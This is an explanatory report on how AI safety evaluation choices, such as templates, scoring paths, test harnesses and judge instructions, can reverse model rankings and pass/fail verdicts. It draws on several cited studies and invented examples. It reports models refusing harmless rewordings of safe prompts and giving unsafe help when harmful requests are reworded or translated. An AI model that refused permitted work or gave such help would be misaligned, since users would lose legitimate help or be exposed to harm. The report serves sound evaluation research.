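# How evaluation design choices can reverse conclusions in AI safety research

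## What evaluators choose, and when a choice reverses a conclusion

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves where bad behaviour would matter, such as whether a chatbot gives instructions for fraud or agrees with a user who is wrong. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots, pose a fixed set of questions, label the answers and report a single number, such as the share of harmful requests the model answered. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulatory frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly draw on them.

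Harmfulness is harder to score than arithmetic. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that an "unsafe" answer often has no objectively correct label, so evaluators infer harm from signs such as compliance with the request or usable detail. This requires many small decisions that the research question does not settle. Several options are often defensible, and sometimes they lead to opposite conclusions.

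### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two chat models gives more help with harmful requests. The evaluator first chooses the test requests, either by writing new ones or by using all or part of a public set, called a benchmark. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the common benchmarks typically hold only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often cut them down further, to as few as 40, with little record of how they chose which to keep. The evaluator then decides on the prompt, which is the full text the model receives, made up of the request and any standing instructions, worked examples or directions about the form of the answer.

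Evaluators also choose the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. An evaluator who doesn't set the temperature gets the default of the harness, the software that poses the questions and computes the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, looked at four public harnesses for the same science test and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

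When the model responds, the evaluator has to decide how long a response may be, how many responses to collect for each request, and which part of the text counts as the answer. A judge then labels the answer. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model that follows a written rubric. If the judge gives a grade instead of a yes or no, the evaluator also has to choose the lowest grade that counts as harmful, such as a 3 or a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

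Evaluators then combine the labels into one figure, which requires deciding how to count technical failures. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it counted a question that kept ending in a connection error as a wrong answer, but for the scores on its public site it clears such errors before publishing. Finally, evaluators compare the two models. They choose whether to report a difference or a ratio, whether to use the same requests for both models, and whether to check if chance could explain the gap.

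A specification is one complete set of these choices, from prompt to final statistic. Eight steps with two defensible options each give 2⁸, or 256, specifications.

### One test, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, which are government bodies that test advanced models, tried running the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports the results. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model got 89.9% of the problems correct in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4%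 in the US's.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A parser written for a different format will mark a right answer wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. If the limit is too low, the model's reasoning is cut off before it gives an answer. After the code was fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

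On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Their scores were 73.3 (UK), 77.5 (Singapore) and 82.7 (US), and no bug accounted for the differences. The US team had let the model reason in writing and had spent extra time tuning its instructions.

The exercise covered one model, so there was no ranking to overturn, and the institutes said they were not seeking safety findings. But specialist teams trying to do the same thing initially got mathematics scores that differed by 6.5 points between Singapore and the US, more than ten times the margin of error the US institute gave for its own score. They found the cause because three teams could compare results, whereas a single team with a score of 89.9% would have had little reason to look. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), an account of safety tests on six models, describes a worse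 case, in which a fault in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark and the scores looked ordinary until someone read the raw responses.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists had met the same problem more than a decade earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that researchers have to make while collecting and analysing data, and rarely make in advance. For example, in roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the more favourable result.

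They simulated experiments on random data with no effect in it. At the conventional 5% significance level, a test on such data should give a false positive one time in twenty. When researchers could choose between two outcome measures, or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. When they could also collect a few more observations, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions, it rose to 60.7%.

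They also ran a real experiment to "show" something impossible. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who had heard a different song. The reported numbers were true, but the short write-up left out a third song, many other questions the students were asked, and the researchers' practice of checking the result after about every ten participants. It also left out that the effect was not significant without adjusting for the age of each student's father.

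*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that analysis choices can invalidate a test's error rates even when the researcher isn't cheating. A researcher may fix one analysis in advance, as in preregistration, or run many and report the best. Gelman and Loken believe most researchers do something in between. They run a single analysis, but choose it after seeing the data. The paper writes this as T(y; φ(y)), where the data y enter the test T both directly and through φ, the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons that the researcher made after seeing y. Different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test, so the usual error rates no longer hold, even though only one test was run.

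The same thing can easily happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose an evaluator expects a new model to be safer than the old one, but the first results don't show that. The evaluator reads some transcripts, notices that the judge has marked several cautious answers as harmful, and tightens the rubric. The change may well be an improvement, but the evaluator wouldn't have read the transcripts if the first results had come out as expected. Gelman and Loken add that this problem matters much less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise.

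Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, applied the idea to machine learning hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training a model, and proposed reporting results for all reasonable values. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) then did so for a dispute over training algorithms, and found that claims about which algorithm is better depended heavily on one setting, the learning rate. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compared research habits in psychology and machine learning. They argued that psychologists drift towards statistical significance and machine learning researchers towards beating the best published score, and that both leave out enough of the procedure that outsiders struggle to refute their claims.

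The closest evidence for safety work concerns language models as labellers, since a model that judges harmfulness is labelling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Reasonable configurations of the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. These errors more often missed a real effect than found a false one. In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. That figure shows how often a deliberate search could reverse a finding, and the search included weak models.

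### Reversals of sign, order and verdict

In this report, a reversal is a change of specification that flips the sign of an effect, the order of two models, or a pass/fail verdict. The following invented example includes all three kinds. Two models each receive 200 harmful requests, and a judge grades every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help). Model A's developer also tries adding a safety instruction to the model's prompt.

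| | Responses graded 4 | Responses graded 5 | Harmful rate if 4 and 5 count | Harmful rate if only 5 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 15% | 10% |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Model A with safety instruction | 26 | 10 | 18% | 5% |

Model A is safer than Model B if grades 4 and 5 both count as harmful (the broad count), but less safe if only grade 5 does (the narrow count). The safety instruction raises Model A's harmful rate by 3 points on the broad count and lowers it by 5 points on the narrow one. If a company releases only models with a harmful rate below 12%, both models fail on the broad count and pass on the narrow one. These reversals don't always occur together. With a release limit of 25%, both models would pass on either count, but their order would still reverse.

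### The statistics

Studies of such reversals use a few measures repeatedly. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 15% is 5 percentage points, although the rate has grown by half.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation. For a rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. Model A's 15% on 200 requests has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its interval runs from about 10% to 20%.

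The bootstrap gets an interval by simulation. The evaluator draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the rate. After doing this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. For Model A that again gives roughly 10% to 20%. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and reserves it for more complicated statistics.

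Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so two benchmarks that order one pair differently have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly opposite rankings have a tau of −1.

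Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each mark 20 of 200 responses as harmful and give the same label to 180. They agree 90% of the time, but judges labelling at random at those rates would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Each judge marked as harmful only 10 of the 20 responses that the other did.

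### Why two specifications disagree

Sometimes a conclusion reverses only because of sampling noise. In the invented example, the gap between the models is 5 points on either count. With 200 requests per model, and the two sets of results treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points on the broad count and from −0.1 to 10.1 on the narrow one. Both intervals include zero, so neither ordering is reliable. Real safety tests are often this small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on a 198-question science test, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Results can vary this way even when the test is repeated unchanged. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing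 evaluation results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Evaluators can reduce noise by collecting more data and using it better. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In one worked case, this removed a third of the variance. Miller also warns about questions that come in groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

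More data will not settle a disagreement that comes from an arbitrary choice, such as two wordings of an instruction that mean the same thing, or two equally sensible rules for handling an empty response. Give each model in the example 2,000 requests at the same rates, and the intervals for the gap shrink to 2.7 to 7.3 points in favour of A on the broad count and 3.4 to 6.6 in favour of B on the narrow one. Each result is now statistically secure, and they contradict each other. (A plain bug, like the faulty parsing in the institutes' exercise, is a different matter. Nobody would defend it, and the evaluator simply repairs it.)

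A third possibility is that the choice changed the construct, the property that the test measures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. They separated each benchmark's requests from its scoring method and scored the same responses with all five methods. On the requests from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, its own method marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the others marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The responses were identical, so sampling noise cannot explain the spread. The methods use different ideas of harm: ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench, at the low end, requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also varied both the requests and the scoring method, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions method because it barely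 distinguished between models. The safest and least safe of their 13 models mostly kept their ranks, but the ones in the middle moved, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions.

A single score can also combine two different behaviors. Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often count how frequently the model changes its answer when a user objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) observes that this flip rate counts correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer. A model with a higher flip rate may therefore be more honest than one with a lower rate.

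Two specifications are equivalent only if the choice between them is arbitrary. An evaluator can then reasonably pool them, because they answer the same question equally well. Whether a choice is arbitrary depends on the claim. A cap on response length is a technical detail if the question is what a model knows, but it is part of the question if the product will run with that cap. The same applies to the threshold in the invented example. If grades 4 and 5 differ only in how lenient the judge was, the reversal means that the test cannot rank the two models. If grade 4 means general background and grade 5 means instructions that someone could follow, then Model A more often gives usable instructions and Model B more often gives some kind of help, so the evaluator has to say which of those "safer" refers to.

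## Choosing the prompt, the answer format and the test software

After picking the test questions, an evaluator must decide how to present them to the model and how to interpret its answers. Benchmark creators often leave these decisions open. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for nine settings each, such as the template, the token limit and the scoring rule. For 44 of the 72 settings, the documentation either gave no value or contradicted the released code.

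### Four settings that change a score

The template is the fixed text around each question. One template might add only the word "Answer:", while another first tells the model that it is a careful and honest assistant, or asks it to think step by step. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting alone can move benchmark scores by tens of points, and Mizrahi and colleagues soon argued that evaluators should test every model with several prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a school science test on which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

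Example answers are solved questions, usually three or five, that the evaluator puts before the real one. They show the model what form an answer should take, so they matter most when the software requires a strict format. On one task in the cybersecurity study, the software read only the last line of each response. Scores on that task differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on whether the prompt had no examples, had some, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model could name the right attack technique in its reasoning but get no credit because it left the name out of the last line.

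Temperature has a large effect on single responses but often a small one on totals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each (a seed fixes the random draws). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got mixed labels across their 20 responses. Some of that variation is noise in the judge's labels, and 5% to 12% of requests got mixed labels even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word.

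In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) measured four models' overall failure rates on 90 safety prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The rate stayed roughly level for three models, but GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish rather than harmful text, so the drop probably wasn't a gain in safety.

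The scoring path is the way the software gets an answer from the model. Two paths are common. In the first, the model writes a response, and the software or a judge finds the answer in it. In the second, the model writes nothing, and the software computes the probability the model assigns to each fixed option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The first path is open to parsing errors like those in the three institutes' exercise, and a model that does well by reasoning in writing can't do so under the second.

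Berriche and colleagues used both paths on RedSage-Bench, a test of cybersecurity knowledge. On generated text, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9%. On probabilities, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. The choice of path therefore reverses the models' ranking, and the researchers consider both paths defensible.

### Is it the model or the scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, using probabilities for multiple-choice questions and text matching for most open-ended ones, and then with a language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. They compared the rankings from different templates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. For four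 open models on the science test, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the model judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the software already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, it was 0.96 without the judge.

This is good evidence that evaluators should fix the scoring before they blame the model, but fixing it doesn't remove the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked the answers to 300 questions across the six benchmarks, and for 27% of the questions the template changed whether the answer was right. Unlike these questions, many safety questions have no correct answer to compare with. When a model judge scores them, the results also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions.

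### SafetyRepro: how often settings reverse an order

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often choices like these reverse a comparison between two models. It tested three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, which are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous).

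They combined four templates, three temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7), three numbers of example answers (none, three and five) and the two scoring paths. Scoring generated text allows all 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of the other settings. Probability scoring involves no sampling, so temperature has no effect and there are only 4 × 3 = 12. Four benchmarks therefore have 48 specifications each, while CrowS-Pairs, which allows only probability scoring, has 12. Testing three models gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells, each holding one model's score on one benchmark under one specification.

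For a pair of models A and B, let N+ be the number of specifications under which A scores higher, N− the number under which B does, and |C| the number of specifications in total. The flip rate is

min(N+, N−) / |C|

or the share of specifications that go against the more common result. It is 0 if no specification reverses the order and 0.5 if they split evenly. On TruthfulQA the highest flip rate for any pair was 0.479, which is 23/48. So 23 specifications favoured one model and at most 25 favoured the other. Someone who picked a specification from this set at random would get the less common result almost half the time.

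The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair of models on each benchmark. The last column leaves out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, the two settings that Li and colleagues considered furthest from standard practice on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Orders reached, out of 6 | All settings | Generated text only | Probabilities only | Without unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
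| TruthfulQA | 5 | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.407 |
| BBQ | 4 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.407 |
| ToxiGen | 5 | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 0.444 |
| XSTest | 6 | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 0.250 | not possible | 0.250 | 0 |

Three models can be ranked in six orders, and on XSTest an evaluator could get any of them by changing the settings. Excluding the two unusual settings leaves five orders, because the sixth appeared only at temperature 0.7. On CrowS-Pairs, all the reversals came from the step-by-step template. The other four benchmarks still had flip rates between 0.333 and 0.444 without those settings, so unusual settings don't explain most of the instability.

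The scoring path explains more of it, at least on TruthfulQA. All 12 specifications with probability scoring put the three models in the same order, while generated text alone gave a flip rate of 0.361, or 13 of 36. Combining the two paths raised the rate to 0.479. The two paths measure different things, so part of the headline figure reflects disagreement between two measurements rather than instability in one. On ToxiGen, though, probability scoring reversed the order of one pair in 5 of 12 specifications, a higher rate than for generated text, so it isn't the steadier method in general.

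Pass/fail verdicts reversed too. With a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B passed under 24 specifications and failed under the other 24.

Some of the reversals must be due to chance, because the flip rate counts a win by one question the same as a win by 20 points. Most of the benchmarks had 295 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. Li and colleagues reran four plain specifications on three random subsets of TruthfulQA, and the order of the models under each specification was the same on every subset, apart from one tie. With the shortest template and generated text, Yi came first, Mistral second and Qwen last, with at least 15 points between neighbours. With a more detailed template, Qwen moved up to first (tied with Yi on one subset) and Mistral fell to last. In the three specifications without the shortest template, neighbouring models were mostly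 2 to 8 points apart, so those orders are less secure than their repetition suggests.

The study's own software at first had a fault of the kind described earlier. It shortened long prompts by cutting text from the end, which removed the test question and left the example answers. After the researchers fixed this and seven other faults and reran everything, some scores changed by as much as 51 points.

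The results cover three small models, which the researchers compressed to run on consumer hardware. They also tested larger versions of two, Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B, but only on the plain specifications. On XSTest, the gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, it grew from 49.4 to 63.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi. The XSTest result may therefore not hold for larger models, but the TruthfulQA problem probably will.

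The researchers also picked the settings by hand. They fixed the list and the formula before they saw the results, so they could not have chosen settings to make the flip rates look worse. But nobody knows how often evaluators use each setting, so 0.479 is not an estimate of how many published comparisons are wrong. It shows only that a reversal was possible. The study did not cover closed models, attacks that try to break a model's safeguards, or the separate problem of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended safety scores.

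### Rewording the request

Templates change the text around a request. The wording of the request is also a choice, and most safety benchmarks use a single one. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a study from August, took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and prepared each in five forms:

- the original English
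- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases
- an indirect or hypothetical version, written by a language model

Five models, all since superseded, received identical texts at temperature 0. A model from a different company then judged whether each response gave usable harmful help. Its judgments agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 responses (kappa of 0.86).

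The table shows the percentage of requests that led to unsafe help. The average covers all five wordings, and the last column counts a request if any of the five wordings got an unsafe response.

| Model | Original wording | Chinese | Indirect | Average | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
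| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

No rewording made every model less safe. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons with the original wording and found six significant differences, only one of which was an increase in unsafe help (GPT-4o-mini in Chinese). But the requests that got unsafe responses varied with the wording. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Randomness in the models does not seem to explain this, because when the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, none of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one.

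Whether a single wording makes models look too safe depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the score is meant to estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help more often with the original wording than with any of the others, so the original overstates its average rate. But it also understates, by almost half, the share of requests for which at least one wording gets unsafe help. If the concern is a determined user who keeps rephrasing, the last column is the relevant one. For ordinary use, an average makes more sense, ideally weighted by how people phrase such requests.

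The models' safety ranking also depends on how the results are combined and which language is tested. Averaging the results puts the five models in the same order as the original wording, but counting any unsafe response moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from third safest to last. Testing only in Chinese would have made GPT-4o-mini look less safe than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reverse of the English result.

Some of these differences arise because the rewording changed the question's meaning. The judge found that the indirect versions kept the harmful intent only 82.4% of the time, against 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. DeepSeek-V3's fall from 18.9% to 6.8% may therefore partly reflect milder questions. But leaving out the rewordings that lost the intent barely changes the last column; Gemini 2.5 Pro goes from 27.8% to 25.9%.

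Rewording also makes models refuse harmless requests. The researchers put 250 safe prompts from XSTest through the same process. For between 6% and 18% of them, the models answered the original wording but refused at least one other. So the models seem unstable in both directions, and a benchmark that counts only unsafe help would miss these refusals. The safe and harmful prompts cover different topics, which makes it hard to say which problem is larger.

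To find out how many wordings an evaluator needs, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the failures in the last column randomly chosen wordings would reveal. One wording revealed 53% on average, two revealed 73%, three revealed 85% and four revealed 93%. These figures are probably too high as a general guide. The total includes only failures found with the five wordings tested, and a sixth would likely reveal more. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same translation software, so they resemble each other more than real users' phrasings would.

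### The test software

Many evaluators install a harness and use its templates and scoring code instead of writing their own. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used packages with the same nominal settings (temperature 0, no example answers and 300 questions). The model's scores on tests with the same name differed by about 22 points. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, the package of the UK's AI Security Institute. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect.

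The packages differ in what they score. On TruthfulQA, for example, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, while Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. The packages also format the prompt differently and may draw different questions from the benchmark, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences. An evaluator who reports the temperature and the number of examples but not the package and its version omits a choice that can change the score by 20 points.

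Even the same package can give different results on a second run. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official HELM records for three models with new local runs. For one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different examples. For another, a model called Pythia had empty responses in the official record and scored zero, but in the local run it produced text and earned a few points. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) found that scores can also change with the backend, the program below the harness that loads and runs the model, and that they change more on factual tests than on bias tests. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, Epoch AI says the score depends very heavily on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages those steps.

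The largest effects in this area come from the cybersecurity study, which ran ten models on 48,662 questions. Berriche and colleagues found that one software setting could change a model's score by more than 80 points. Under RedSage-Bench's settings, the software stopped reading at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software stopped before any answer appeared and the model scored 0.0%. When the researchers let it finish, it scored 85.9%. Another benchmark, SecEval, limited responses to five tokens, but the company hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the model's score of 0.3% came from letters that happened to be in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

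Nobody would defend either setting for these models, so the headline figure mostly measures the effect of faulty settings. The study also lists four choices that are open to reasonable disagreement and have large effects. One is the scoring path. Another is how strictly to read the text. On RedSage-Bench, one model scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning did. A third is whether to give partial credit. In a test that asks who carried out an attack, accepting related groups raised Qwen3.6's score from 32% to 62%.

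The fourth is whether to count responses that the software can't read. On a task about the causes of software flaws, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. Leaving out the unreadable responses gives a score of 100%, and counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. In a later rerun, with revised settings and a language model to read the new responses, the score was 70.9%. In this case, noticing that 998 responses were unreadable was much more important than deciding whether to count them.

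That rerun applied one consistent set of rules to all the benchmarks, and nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. On a 100-question test of computer security, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, and the four models that developers had specialised for cybersecurity all fell by three to seven places. The choice of questions does not explain the shifts of three or more places, which almost always kept their direction when the researchers resampled the questions. But the new rules both repaired faults and settled debatable choices, so the rank changes don't show how often two sound specifications would disagree. Some positions hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its place on six of the eight benchmarks. The benchmarks measure knowledge of security, not safe behaviour. Line breaks and token limits could also distort a safety test,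 where an empty response might be counted as a refusal, but the study did not test that.

Evaluators can test some of these choices without running the model again. If they save every raw response, they can change how the software reads and counts the answers, then recompute the score. A new template, temperature or token limit requires new responses. It therefore makes sense to save the full text from the start, and to count the empty and unreadable responses before looking at the scores.

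## Choosing the judge and the rubric

Once an evaluator has the responses, a judge has to label them. Having people read tens of thousands of responses is too slow and expensive, so most large safety evaluations use a second language model as the judge.

### The parts of a judge

A language-model judge receives one text containing its instructions, the original request and the response. It writes a verdict, which software then reads, for example by checking whether the first word is "Yes" or "No". The evaluator chooses the judge model, the wording of the instructions, the rubric (the part that defines harm) and the scale. The model can be a general chat model or a classifier trained on labelled examples for this one task.

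Popular benchmarks choose their judges and rubrics in very different ways. The table shows the five scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. A scorer here means the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and scale.

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | What counts towards "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | yes/no | The response raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | How far the response complies against policy |
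| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | yes/no | The response contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | No refusal, plus specific and convincing content |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | yes/no | The response gives some level of answer |

Changing only the judge model can more than halve the measured rate of full compliance. *MUSE* (2026), which introduces a platform for safety tests, used two models to judge the same 190 responses from simulated attacks, with the same instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. In all 14 cases where the two disagreed about full compliance, GPT-4o applied the label and GPT-5.2 did not. The team chose GPT-5.2 for two sensible reasons. It was more conservative, and GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test.

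### Twelve versions of one set of instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied only its instructions. Six models each responded once to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response once with each of 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 versions defined a response as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request.

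In half of the versions, Zhang told the judge to split the response into claims and check each one, and in the other half, to give a single overall assessment. Within each half, some versions also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labeled harmful.

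| Instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall assessment, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall assessment, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 28.7). Rewording alone accounts for most of this difference, with 20 points in the first row. Averaged over the six models, the full difference was 13.4 points, and the largest difference between wordings of the same instructions was 10.8. Some models' rates hardly changed, such as GPT-4.1's, which stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

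Wording 3 gave the highest rate in every row. Its persona is a "seasoned content safety specialist", while wording 1 uses a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang suggests that such phrases make the judge more or less strict. But the persona can't be the whole explanation, because wording 3 also raised the rate in the versions without a persona.

The models' order was much steadier than their rates. The mean Kendall's tau between the rankings from two versions was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so on average, two versions ranked fewer than one pair in opposite orders. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions, and most reversals were among the middle-ranked models. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two versions in 83.6% of resamples, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 67.9%.

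Those percentages overstate the disagreement, because a resample counts if any two of the 12 versions disagree, however slightly. In the full results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than GLM-5 under only two versions, by 1.8 and 0.2 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version, by 0.6 points. An evaluator would therefore have ranked these models nearly the same way with any version. But the choice of version would matter to a company that released only models with a harmful rate below 20%, because DeepSeek V3 passes under three versions and fails under the other nine.

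Copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a book, account for much of the swing. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, which is enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang's rubric fits these requests poorly because a page of a novel isn't obviously "actionable information". *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses software to check whether the response reproduces passages of the original, rather than a language model judge, which struggles to tell copied text from text merely inspired by it. Following this procedure would avoid the largest source of variation that Zhang found.

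Zhang also had no outside check that the 12 versions meant the same thing, and didn't measure how often the judge changes its verdict when given identical text twice. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the agent had broken a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy and kept a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved the meaning on six points, such as scope and exceptions. Rerunning each judge on identical text changed up to 6.8% of verdicts.

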